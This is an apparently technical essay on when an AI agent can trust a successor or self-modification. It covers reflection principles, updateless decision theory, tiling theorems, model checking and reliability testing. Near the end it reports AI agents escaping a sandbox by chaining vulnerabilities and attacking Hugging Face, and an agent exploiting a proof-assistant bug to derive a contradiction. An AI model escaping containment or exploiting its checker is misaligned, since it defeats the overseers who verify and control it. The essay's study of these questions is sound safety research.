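The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has the same one-sided form as total trust, with "at least about t" in place of "at least t". It covers single sentences, and a companion theorem about expectations extends it to quantities such as payoffs. An inductor therefore comes close to total trust in its later self, but only in the limit and only for quantities that a program can list efficiently.

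### Reflection and free information

Van Fraassen's principle that a rational agent should defer to its future credences demands more. Applied to a successor, it requires the predecessor, on the supposition that the successor has certain credences, to adopt exactly those credences. A predecessor that satisfies this principle always values its successor, because if it learned what the successor believes, it would agree with the successor's choice.

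The statistician I. J. Good proved a well-known special case in 1967, in which the successor is the same agent after a free observation. He showed that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to do worse by looking before it chooses. For example, an agent with credence 0.5 that an unchecked pair wins will leave the registers alone and earn $0. If it can check the pair for free, it will write the pair only if it wins, which happens half the time, so the check is worth $10 on average.

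If the successor is certain of its own credences, the predecessor values it exactly when the predecessor satisfies van Fraassen's principle. But agents that reason about themselves often lack this certainty, and the principle then fails. Suppose the predecessor has credence 0.5 that a pair wins, and the successor's credence in a win is 0.9 if the pair wins and 0.2 if it loses. The successor is unsure which credence it has, since it could otherwise infer whether the pair wins. The principle requires the predecessor to have credence 0.9 in a win on the supposition that the successor does. But the successor has that credence only if the pair wins, so the supposition makes the predecessor certain of a win.

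The predecessor should still let this successor decide, since the successor is closer to the truth in both cases. If a win paid $20 and a loss cost only $20, the successor would write the pair exactly when it wins, for an average of $10, while the predecessor could expect $0 by deciding for itself.

A popular repair of van Fraassen's principle is too weak for a handover. It requires the predecessor to adopt the credences that the successor would have after learning what its own credences are. If we reverse the example, the successor's credence in a win is 0.2 when the pair wins and 0.8 when the pair loses. This successor would know whether the pair wins if it learned its own credence, so it qualifies as an expert under the repaired principle. But it acts on the credences it actually has, so at even stakes it would write the pair exactly when the pair loses.

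The case of 0.9 and 0.2 also shows how a handover differs from a consultation. At the earlier stakes of $20 and $1,000, an agent should write only if its credence in a win is above 98%. A successor with credence 0.9 leaves the registers alone, so the handover earns $0. A predecessor that only asks for the successor's credence becomes certain of the win when it hears 0.9, writes the pair and earns $10 on average. Total trust guarantees that the successor decides at least as well as the predecessor could without consulting it, but the predecessor may do better by asking for the successor's credence and making the decision itself.

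According to Dorst and colleagues, an agent totally trusts its successor exactly when it expects the successor's estimates of every quantity to be at least as accurate as its own, by any reasonable measure of accuracy. They also connect total trust to avoiding sure losses in betting. If an agent moves to credences that it does not value in advance, a bookmaker can offer it one choice before the move and one after that together guarantee a loss, even though the agent can decline to bet each time.

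All of this describes the predecessor's attitude, not the successor's merits, so a badly informed predecessor can totally trust a bad successor. The framework also assumes that the successor uses its credences to pursue the predecessor's goals, and that each option yields the same utility in a given world regardless of how the agent chose it. The second assumption fails for an agent that others can predict, and such an agent may want a successor that makes decisions in a different way.

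### Updateless decision theory

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because by then paying only loses it $10. If it could rewrite itself before the flip, it would build a successor that pays, so ordinary expected-utility maximisation does not tile here.

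Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10 and has no need to rewrite itself.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses an action for each observation separately. It uses its original credences to calculate the expected utility of each action, conditional on the agent responding to that observation with that action, and picks the action with the highest. An agent that chooses this way can coordinate badly with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, but it knows which press it is making. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If its credence that the other press will be red is above 2/3, red looks better than green, so the agent can end up pressing red both times.

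UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing a complete policy, a table that assigns an action to every possible observation. It compares whole tables and picks the one with two greens.

### Why Demski prefers this route

The LessWrong commenter who had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling was evidently Abram Demski, since the comment answers a question to the post's author and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists the post as Demski's. Demski also thought that the probabilistic solutions looked less suspicious than the proof-based ones, and that maximising expected value describes agents better anyway. Demski would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove a safety condition for every action. This would include proving that the properties tile under reasonable assumptions, then checking what happens when those assumptions are slightly false. Demski still expected Löb-like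 reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents, with Payor's lemma as a possible replacement for Löb's theorem.

The questioner would have preferred to assume that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed, which might avoid the problem of full self-improvement. Demski replied that if we don't know what algorithm a system has learned, we can't rule out agents inside it that have their own opinions about self-improvement.

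### Three tiling theorems

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The two agents can be the same system at different moments, or a human and an AI.

Demski and colleagues model an agent with a policy that chooses an action for each observation, which includes the agent's memory. Some actions are edits, which force the policy to choose certain actions for certain other observations. Every edit has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot might only pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. The effective policy is the result of replacing each edit with its twin and writing the forced actions into the policy, repeatedly, until no edits remain. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends in a single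 result, which excludes edits that loop or conflict.

The first theorem, about UDT 1.1, assumes policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. For example, an environment may penalise an agent for walking east but not for being written in C++. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that contains edits, because the edit-free policy with the same effective behaviour has the same expected utility. Some such assumption is necessary because an environment could otherwise reward agents for abandoning their decision theory.

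However, this agent hardly needs to trust itself, because it settles every future answer in one enormous calculation. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for that reason and turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses each answer only when the relevant observation arrives.

For UDT 1.0, the second theorem adds an assumption called policy coordination: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of its answers, judged alone, must also look at least as good to the agent as the actual one. The button-presser stuck on red violates this assumption, because two greens are better overall but each green looks worse alone. An agent with policy coordination cannot strictly prefer an edit. Its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual one and contains no edits, so the effective policy's answer to the current observation must look at least as good to the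 agent as the edit. The proof is valid but explains little, because the agent trusts its later decisions only by virtue of the theorem's assumption that it considers them good. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

The third theorem replaces policy coordination with reasoning that the agent could plausibly do. It makes five assumptions about UDT 1.0:

- Limited self-modification: an edit changes the answer to exactly one other observation, and the forced answer is not itself an edit.
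- Fine-grained fairness: an edit is worth the same as its harmless twin together with the news that the agent will give the forced answer anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: the agent values "whichever later action belongs to the best combination of a present and a later action" at least as highly as it values that best combination when spelled out. (An argmax is the option that gives the highest value.)
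- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best alone also belongs to the best combination.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will produce.

Suppose the agent could now make an edit that forces it to write 2 and 6 later. The proof shows that it gains nothing by doing so:

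1. By fine-grained fairness, the edit is worth the same as the twin plus the news "I will write 2 and 6 later".
2. The twin is an ordinary action, so this is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, plus the same news.
3. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later.
4. By faith in joint argmax, that is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, plus the news "later I will take whichever action belongs to the best combination".
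5. By action coordination, this news amounts to "later I will take whichever action looks best alone".
6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent already knew that, so the news adds nothing.

The edit is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action now. The agent never has to work out what it will do later or prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, as Armstrong's argument suggested. This shows only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer an edit. It doesn't determine which the agent will choose if an edit ties with leaving things alone.

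Fine-grained fairness is open to question because forcing an action differs from learning that one would have chosen it. An agent that expects to check its pairs before writing them will treat the news "I will write this pair" as evidence that the pair wins. An edit that forces the agent to write an unchecked pair provides no such evidence. The proof still holds, since step 1 only needs the edit to be worth no more than the news.

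### Knowing the value of a choice in advance

The most important condition is faith in joint argmax, and it is hard to satisfy. Suppose the agent will later choose between actions A and B. It expects $20 if it chooses A and $10 if it chooses B. It knows that it will take whichever action its rule ranks higher, but it has not worked out the ranking and has credence 0.8 that it will take A. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = $18. An edit that forces A is worth $20, so the agent prefers the edit. Comparing the edits shows that A is better, but an updateless agent keeps evaluating its options with its original credences, which don't include that result.

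Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, which they call almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also mention that the agent might overestimate the value of leaving the choice open, since the assumption is only an inequality. The other assumptions rule that out if the agent's credences obey the ordinary laws of probability. The value of leaving the choice open is then an average over the later actions the agent thinks it might take, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. It can equal the largest only if all those actions are equally good, so once the agent has settled on its best present action, it can be unsure what it will do later only in that case.

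The agent's trust therefore rests on an assumption about its estimates of its own later choices, rather than on a proof of soundness. The theorem does not require those estimates to be accurate. An agent that wrongly expects $20 from every later action, including one that loses $1,000, trusts itself as much as an agent whose estimates are correct.

The agent also needs credences about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest using the framework of Christiano and colleagues for this, but an agent that knows its credences only to within a margin could not be certain which of two actions its rule ranks higher when their values are nearly equal. Action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure both require credence 1 in statements about such rankings.

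### Only one changed decision

The theorem covers only limited self-modification, in which an edit changes the agent's answer to one observation. This excludes most of what people mean by a successor, since a new program would answer every observation in its own way. Applying the theorem to one answer at a time does not extend it to such programs, because a set of changes can be worth making even when no single change is.

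A three-press version of the button game shows this. Three greens pay $10, three reds pay $5, and any mixture pays nothing. The agent treats the presses as independent and is 99.9% sure that each will be red. It meets the theorem's assumptions to within one cent. Forcing one later press to be red would gain it about half a cent, and forcing one to be green would cost it nearly $5. Yet a successor that pressed green all three times would earn about $5 more than the agent expects to earn. Each pair of decisions looks well coordinated, and the failure appears only when all three change together.

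Demski and colleagues think the restriction can be greatly weakened, but not removed for agents that learn from experience. An agent cannot learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time most of the consequences are still to come.

### Copying a rival's moves

Diffractor (2018), in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, had already tried to cover complete replacements. On each turn, an agent outputs an action and a program that takes over on the next turn. Diffractor aims to show that an expected-utility maximiser will keep choosing another expected-utility maximiser. The proof covers only one step ahead, which might keep small errors from compounding over a long chain. It rests on four assumptions.

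The first is that "I take an action" has the same expected utility as the particular action the agent will take. This resembles faith in joint argmax, and some agents violate it. For example, an agent that plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor may expect to win half the time with either heads or tails, while knowing that it will lose whichever it picks.

The environment must also be fair, and the agent must be able to steal strategies. Diffractor gives the example of an environment that rewards a dance. The agent is unsure of the steps, but another program can perform them. If the agent can compute that program's next move, it can copy the move and keep its own way of deciding. Otherwise, it has a good reason to hand over control to it, even in a fair environment.

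This assumption fails when the predecessor can't compute its successor's moves, which is also when a handover would be most useful. Such a predecessor will sometimes be right to become a different agent. The dance case shows that an expected-utility maximiser should not always want tiling.

The last assumption is that the agent trusts its future expectations even when it supposes that some further claim is true. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences. Diffractor answered that the proof needs this trust only for claims the agent settles by the relevant day, but later became less confident that the assumption holds for all suppositions.

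Diffractor called the proof unsatisfactory because it relies on exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit. The proof also requires the agent always to take the action that looks best, so it fails if the agent explores by occasionally taking a random action to learn what happens. But without exploration, the agent's expectations about actions it never takes can become nonsense, and the proof depends on those expectations too.

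### Making a logical inductor updateless

Demski and colleagues want to replace their agent's ideal credences with a logical inductor's. The immediate problem is that an updateless agent acts on its earliest credences, which can be almost anything in a logical inductor.

The aim is for the agent to use later information whenever that helps, and a variant of counterfactual mugging shows when it does. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after these particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if its credence in heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over every series of practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and treat the coin as fair. The hope is that an updateless inductor would treat the results of its own thinking in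 the same way.

For that, it needs a counterpart to an observation. The natural choice is its complete list of prices on a given day. But an inductor prices only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence that writes out tomorrow's whole list is far too long to be among them. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, Bayesian logical induction, adds credences for these long sentences under two main rules:

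- On the supposition that tomorrow's list is Q, today's credence in any sentence is its price in Q.
- Today's price of a sentence is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by today's credences in the possible lists.

For example, if a sentence is priced at 60 cents today, the credences might be 2/3 that its price will be 50 cents tomorrow and 1/3 that it will be 80 cents. Each day's price change is then an ordinary update on an observation, and the first rule is van Fraassen's principle applied to tomorrow's prices. Sentences that refer to their own later prices would make this rule contradictory for an ideal reasoner. Eisenstat's version avoids the contradiction because it enforces only the logic of "and", "or" and "not" on any one day.

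The rules still allow a useless solution, in which the inductor is certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. It would then have given credence 0 to every price change that occurs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions, such as requiring the expectation of a sum to equal the sum of the expectations, would lead to a tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

### Allowing for errors

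*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online note, keeps the third theorem but allows faith in joint argmax to be slightly false. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, then no edit is worth more than ε above the best ordinary action. This derivation is correct. The proof uses the assumption only once, at step 4, and the remaining steps are equalities, so the error does not grow. In the example with actions A and B, ε is $2, which is exactly what the agent would gain by forcing A.

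The note extends this to errors in action coordination and in knowledge of the decision procedure, and the three errors add up. It measures utility on a scale from 0 to 1, which in the register task would run from a loss of $1,000 to a gain of $20. A total error of 0.02 would then correspond to $20.40, more than the prize itself. An agent needs much smaller errors before the theorem is useful for a $20 decision.

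The note also argues that these errors fade on average as an agent learns from repeated rounds, but its support for this is weaker. A central lemma divides by the probability of a condition such as "the agent takes this action now", and assumes that this probability stays above some fixed positive number. That assumption may not hold for actions the agent has stopped taking. Even if the average error tends to zero, the error can still be large in any particular round, including the one in which the agent hands over control.

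One of the note's remedies is a commitment to explore. The agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely, so that the loss per round tends to zero. In the register task, such an agent would keep writing losing pairs at $1,000 each, and its total losses from exploration would grow without limit. The edits still change only one answer, and the note leaves open the case of a successor that runs its own inductor. The note accepts that this remedy is unavailable to a predecessor that decides only once, because it can't practise.

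## What can model checking with error bounds establish about a successor?

An expected-utility maximiser can decide whether to hand over once it knows how likely its successor is to lose the $1,000. Model checking is one way to calculate that probability. In its original form, it gives a yes-or-no answer by examining every state that a model of a system can reach. The model lists the possible states and the moves between them. The checking program starts from the initial state and follows every move until it finds a path to a bad state or has no new states to visit. If it finds no such path, it has proved that the model never reaches a bad state. In the register task, the bad states are those in which the registers hold a losing pair.

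A yes-or-no answer is of little help when every available successor has some chance of failing. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each move and calculates the probability of reaching a bad state. Statistical model checking estimates that probability from random runs.

### A chain with one bad state

The simplest probabilistic model is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Suppose that a successor is always in one of three states:

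- While it is working, it makes an error with probability 0.01 per step and otherwise keeps working.
- After an error, it fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise repairs the error and goes back to work.
- Once it has failed, it stays failed.

Let w(n) be the probability that a working successor fails within n steps, and e(n) the same probability for a successor that has just made an error. Both are 0 when n is 0, and after that

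w(n + 1) = 0.99 × w(n) + 0.01 × e(n),

e(n + 1) = 0.9 × w(n) + 0.1.

The values of w(1), w(2) and w(3) are 0, 0.001 and 0.00199, and w(1,000) is about 0.63. Over an unlimited run, the two probabilities converge to values w and e that satisfy both equations. The first equation gives w = e, and the second then gives w = 1, so failure is certain. The successor lasts 1,010 steps on average, but the register task's break-even risk of about 2% allows a run of only 20 steps.

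Often nobody can assign probabilities to the successor's decisions. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain that leaves such choices open, and the checker calculates the highest failure probability over every possible way of making them. This fits the Vingean principle because the predecessor only has to list the successor's options.

### When to stop calculating

If the successor can also finish its job and shut down safely, with probability 0.001 per step while it is working, the first equation becomes w = 0.989 × w + 0.01 × e, and the probability that the successor ever fails drops from 1 to exactly 0.5.

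For large models, checkers usually find such values by value iteration, which starts every unknown value at 0 and applies the equations repeatedly. It usually stops when no value changes by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, the second round raises w from 0 to 0.001 and changes nothing else, so the calculation stops. It gives a failure probability of 0.1%, but the true probability is 50%.

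The rule measures how much the values change each round, not how far they are from their limits. In this chain, w covers only about 0.2% of the remaining distance per round, so it can change by 0.001 and still be about 0.5 from its limit. A smaller tolerance would help here, but no tolerance is small enough for every model.

This mistake occurs in real tools. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues tested two model checkers on a 41-state model with a true probability of 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and MRMC returned 0. Such cases seem to be uncommon, since value iteration meets its tolerance on most of the case studies people have considered, according to *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019). But the output looks the same whether or not the tolerance is met, so a predecessor that relies on the usual rule has no error bound.

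Haddad and Monmege solved the problem in *Reachability in MDPs* with interval iteration. Their algorithm runs the same update from two starting points, one with the unknown values at 0 and the other with them at 1. The update preserves order, so the true value always lies between the two results, and the algorithm stops when they are close enough. For the successor that can shut down, the interval runs from 43% to 57% after 1,000 rounds and is one percentage point wide after about 2,320.

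When the model contains choices, the upper value can get stuck. Suppose the working successor can also wait, which leaves it in the same state. Waiting then has an upper value of 1 because the state does, and the state keeps that value because waiting is an option. The agents in the procrastination paradox supported one another's confidence in a similarly circular way. The algorithm avoids the problem by removing such loops before it starts.

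*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves interval iteration correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and extends the proof to fast, low-level code. The code rounds in a controlled direction, so that rounding errors cannot push a bound past the true value. Machine-checked proof is useful here because an earlier replacement for value iteration, which its inventors had proved correct on paper, was published with an omission that showed up on only 1 of 78 benchmark models.

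### Sampling runs

A model may have too many states to examine, or it may exist only as a simulator. The predecessor can then run it many times and count the failures. Let p be the true failure probability and p̂ the fraction of k independent runs that fail. Hoeffding's inequality, which Okamoto had already proved for this case in 1959, states that the probability of p̂ missing p by ε or more is at most

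2 × e^(−2kε²).

If the predecessor accepts a probability δ of such a miss, it needs this expression to be at most δ. Solving for k gives

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.01. The logarithm of 200 is about 5.3, and dividing by 0.0002 gives about 26,500 runs. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% nearly doubles it. The number of states does not appear in the formula, which is the main attraction of sampling.

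Each run has to end with a verdict, which is easy if the question has a time limit. Without one, the simulator must detect when a run can no longer reach a bad state. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues explain in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) that this requires extra information about the model, such as a lower bound on its smallest transition probability, and possibly a record of every state the run has visited.

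Budde and colleagues also found that many tools are less reliable than their stated confidence, often because they use the bell-curve (normal) approximation. This approximation can be badly wrong when failures are rare. If 1,000 runs contain no failure, its 95% interval shrinks to the single value 0. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, this happens 37% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. It is never less reliable than its stated confidence, and it needs fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality.

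### Wald's sequential test

The predecessor often needs to know only whether the failure rate is above or below a threshold. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons used a test by Abraham Wald that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the register task, the predecessor could call a successor good if it loses at most 1% of the time and bad if it loses at least 3% of the time, and allow a 5% chance of error in each case.

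The test tracks the probability of the results so far at a loss rate of 3%, divided by their probability at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, and each loss multiplies it by 3. The predecessor accepts the successor when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19. It therefore accepts a successor that starts with 145 clean runs in a row, and rejects one that starts with three losses. Each loss adds about 54 to the number of clean runs needed for acceptance.

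The test takes about 290 runs on average at a loss rate of 1%, and about 200 at 3%, by Wald's approximation. A test with a fixed number of runs needs a little over 500 if it uses exact binomial probabilities, and about 15,000 if it uses Hoeffding's inequality. Wald's test gives no guarantee if the true rate lies between 1% and 3%. Younes and Simmons call this range the indifference region, because the user should not mind which verdict the test gives.

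They also state the guarantee as a limit on the probability that the property is false, given that the test has accepted it. That is a credence, and the test's error rates alone do not determine it. (The paper also prints the conditions for acceptance and rejection the wrong way round.)

### Runs without a failure

A careful predecessor will usually test a successor that never fails in testing. If the failure rate is q, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The predecessor wants this to be at most 5% for every failure rate at or above some limit q₀, so it needs

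n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q₀), or roughly 3/q₀.

In the register task, q₀ is the break-even risk of 20/1,020. By the formula, the predecessor needs 152 clean runs to state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below break-even. If a losing pair cost $1 million, the predecessor would need about 150,000. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, it would need about three billion clean runs.

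The runs must be independent and must resemble the situations the successor will face. If they came in batches of ten near-identical cases, 152 clean runs would count for only about 15, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 2% to about 18%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model tests in which one failure can change the probability that the next test fails.

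### The barrier for very reliable software

Aircraft and nuclear plants need failure probabilities around one in a billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that no practical amount of testing can establish such figures. In their example, a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The average wait for a first failure would be 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel.

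Butler and Finelli then examined two apparent solutions. One is to extrapolate from the reliability gained by fixing bugs. In one experiment, six fixes reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The other is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails on one input in a million, the whole system would fail on about three inputs in a trillion if the failures were independent. But programmers make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing the original claim. A predecessor that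 had three copies of a neural network vote on each pair would have even less reason to assume independence.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely get inputs and can be tested much faster than they run. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 1.3 years. A software successor may well fit this exception. If a simulated run takes one second and the predecessor has 10,000 processors, it can finish three billion runs in three and a half days. It is then difficult to make the simulated inputs match the real ones closely enough, because a mismatch on one input in a million would be too large to support a claim about one in a billion.

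Systems that must be tested in the real world still need a very large amount of testing to show that they are safe. US drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimated that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well. Statisticians have since tried to reduce such numbers by including what engineers know before the test. The method in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) requires only one prior belief, such as 90% credence that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver, and assumes the least favourable set of credences consistent with it. If that prior credence is 90%, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough for 95% credence that the car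 is as safe as a human driver. If it is 10%, it takes 476 million miles, which is more than RAND's estimate.

For the register task, the same calculation starts from a prior credence that the successor's loss rate is at most a hundredth of break-even. A predecessor with 90% prior credence needs 39 clean runs, and one with 10% needs 263. The calculation now gives a credence, which a decision requires, but the first predecessor saves 113 runs only because it was already confident. That confidence needs separate grounds, such as a formal check of a simple safety mechanism.

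Clean runs of an old version do not count as runs of the new one, so every edit a self-modifying agent makes could reset its count to zero. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that carries evidence across a change, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. A predecessor would first have to test that assumption by comparing itself with its successor. The same paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a system starts with a small deployment and gets a larger one as its safe record grows. This limits early damage, but it requires an overseer who can still stop the rollout after the handover has begun.

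### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

Model checking establishes a stated property of one model, for example that a certain chain reaches its failed state within 1,000 steps with a probability between 0.62 and 0.64. It never requires inferring S from "my successor has proved S". The calculation is finite and uses fractions, so it can be carried out in PA whatever the successor believes. If the successor chooses its pairs by searching for proofs, the model includes that search as part of the successor's behaviour. The check applies to the resulting pair, whether or not the proof was sound.

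The predecessor may still want to trust its checker in general, without repeating every calculation. That requires a claim of the form "if the checker accepts S, then S", which looks like the soundness schema. But the checker always halts, so when S is false, the theory can prove the implication by proving that the checker does not accept S. This method isn't available for a search through proofs of unlimited length, because the search may never halt. Kohlen and colleagues' theorem is a general claim of the safe kind, covering every finite Markov decision process but only one type of question about it.

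The predecessor still has to trust the theory in which it proves the checker correct and the software that verifies the proof, which can also be faulty. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that one release of the proof assistant Lean fixed three soundness problems that AI systems had found, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction.

The predecessor also learns nothing about conclusions the successor will reach outside the model. If the successor may build its own successors, the model has to include their behaviour too.

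### Safety claims without a time limit

Suppose a successor contains a counter and writes winning pairs for 1,000 steps, then a losing pair at step 1,001. No number of 1,000-step runs would reveal this. A single longer run would refute the claim that the successor never loses $1,000, but no finite collection of clean runs can confirm it. (A claim about a failure rate behaves differently. One loss does not refute "the loss rate is below 2%", so tests of rates can only ever give verdicts with an error rate.)

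Kang and Kim show that better testing does not remove this asymmetry. They consider any program that proposes test inputs, however well trained, together with any computable rule for when to give up. Any violation this procedure finds is real, but under mild assumptions about what counts as a violation, it gives up on infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding a table of them would produce a procedure that decides for every program whether it is safe, which Turing's theorem on the halting problem rules out.

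In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents in an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents got out by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The earlier tests could all have been correct and still missed this, since each covered only one case.

A predecessor may still be able to prove that one particular successor is safe. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could visit every state. But n bits of memory allow 2ⁿ states, so just 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The practical method is to use an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every possible step and rules out a violation. In the register task, the invariant could be "the registers are untouched, or they hold a pair that has passed the multiplication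 check". The predecessor can verify this from the code one step at a time, and the result then covers runs of any length. Such an invariant is available only if someone designs the successor to have one, so Kang and Kim advise building a system so that a safety proof exists before deployment.

### Learned agents and wrong models

All these guarantees are about a model of the successor. An ordinary program's code largely determines its model. Nobody can read a neural network's behaviour off its weights in the same way, so researchers have to construct a model from what the network does.

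A language model comes closest to supplying its own Markov chain, because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. The text so far can serve as the chain's state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking to such chains, using PCTL, a formal language for claims like "the probability of ever reaching a bad state is below 2%". The main obstacle is the number of states, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ texts of just five tokens.

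*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) drops unlikely continuations and proves a bound on the resulting error. For example, if the dropped texts have a total probability of 3%, and the checker finds that bad texts among the rest have a total probability of 1%, the true probability of a bad text is between 1% and 4%. A predecessor with a limit of 2% could not tell from this result whether its successor is within the limit.

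An agent that acts in the world is harder to model, since its environment also affects what happens next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reduces each situation to a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often the agent moves from one of these states to another and uses the frequencies as the probabilities of a Markov chain. PRISM then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that falls below a threshold such as 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In tests on simulated household tasks, the warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without them.

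This shows that a rough model can be useful, but it falls far short of a guarantee for a handover. Wang and colleagues give a theorem for how many observations make the learned chain accurate. Their driving experiments used 30 recorded runs per scenario, which they state is well below what the theorem requires. The required number of observations grows with the square of a factor that measures how strongly small errors in the chain affect the final answer. For driving, that factor is between ten million and a hundred million.

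The three-state successor shows how such errors grow. If its probability of finishing its job is 0.001 per step, it fails half the time. If the true probability is 0.002, it fails a third of the time. An error of 0.001 in one transition probability therefore changes the failure probability by 17 percentage points, and interval iteration would give an equally tight interval whether the model was right or wrong.

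More observations would not correct a badly chosen set of states. The theorem compares the learned chain with a true chain over the same states, so it assumes that such a chain exists. If the robot behaves differently after an hour of work and no state records the time, its next move depends on more than the present state, and the comparison has no clear meaning.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) also models agents as Markov chains, but uses closed-form solutions that take less than a microsecond to evaluate, compared with 5 to 28 milliseconds for a checker like the one in *ProbGuard*. It finds that the point after which an agent can hardly avoid an unsafe state depends on the type of task. A predecessor that relies on a chain learned from one type of task may therefore misjudge how safe a successor would be on another.

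Such work is still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying the behaviour of language-model agents, found that only one of the studies it included, *ProbGuard*, treats safety as a matter of probability. These systems mostly watch an agent while it runs. To use one for a handover, the predecessor would need recorded runs of the successor, because a chain learned from the predecessor's behaviour describes the program being replaced.

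## What does a comparative test of a successor establish?

Model checking and clean test runs can show that a successor's failure rate is below some limit. A predecessor that already does its job fairly well also needs to determine whether the successor would do it better. It can compare both programs' scores on the same tasks, but the successor could score higher by luck. The predecessor therefore needs to determine how often its test would favour a successor that is no better. The best-known self-improving coding agents accept changes without determining this rate.

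### The Gödel machine

The strictest comparison is a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program in which one part acts on the environment while another searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function that includes the cost of time spent searching. The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a proposed rewrite and a proof. The machine carries out the rewrite if the proof ends in this "target theorem":

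utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of leaving the program as it is.

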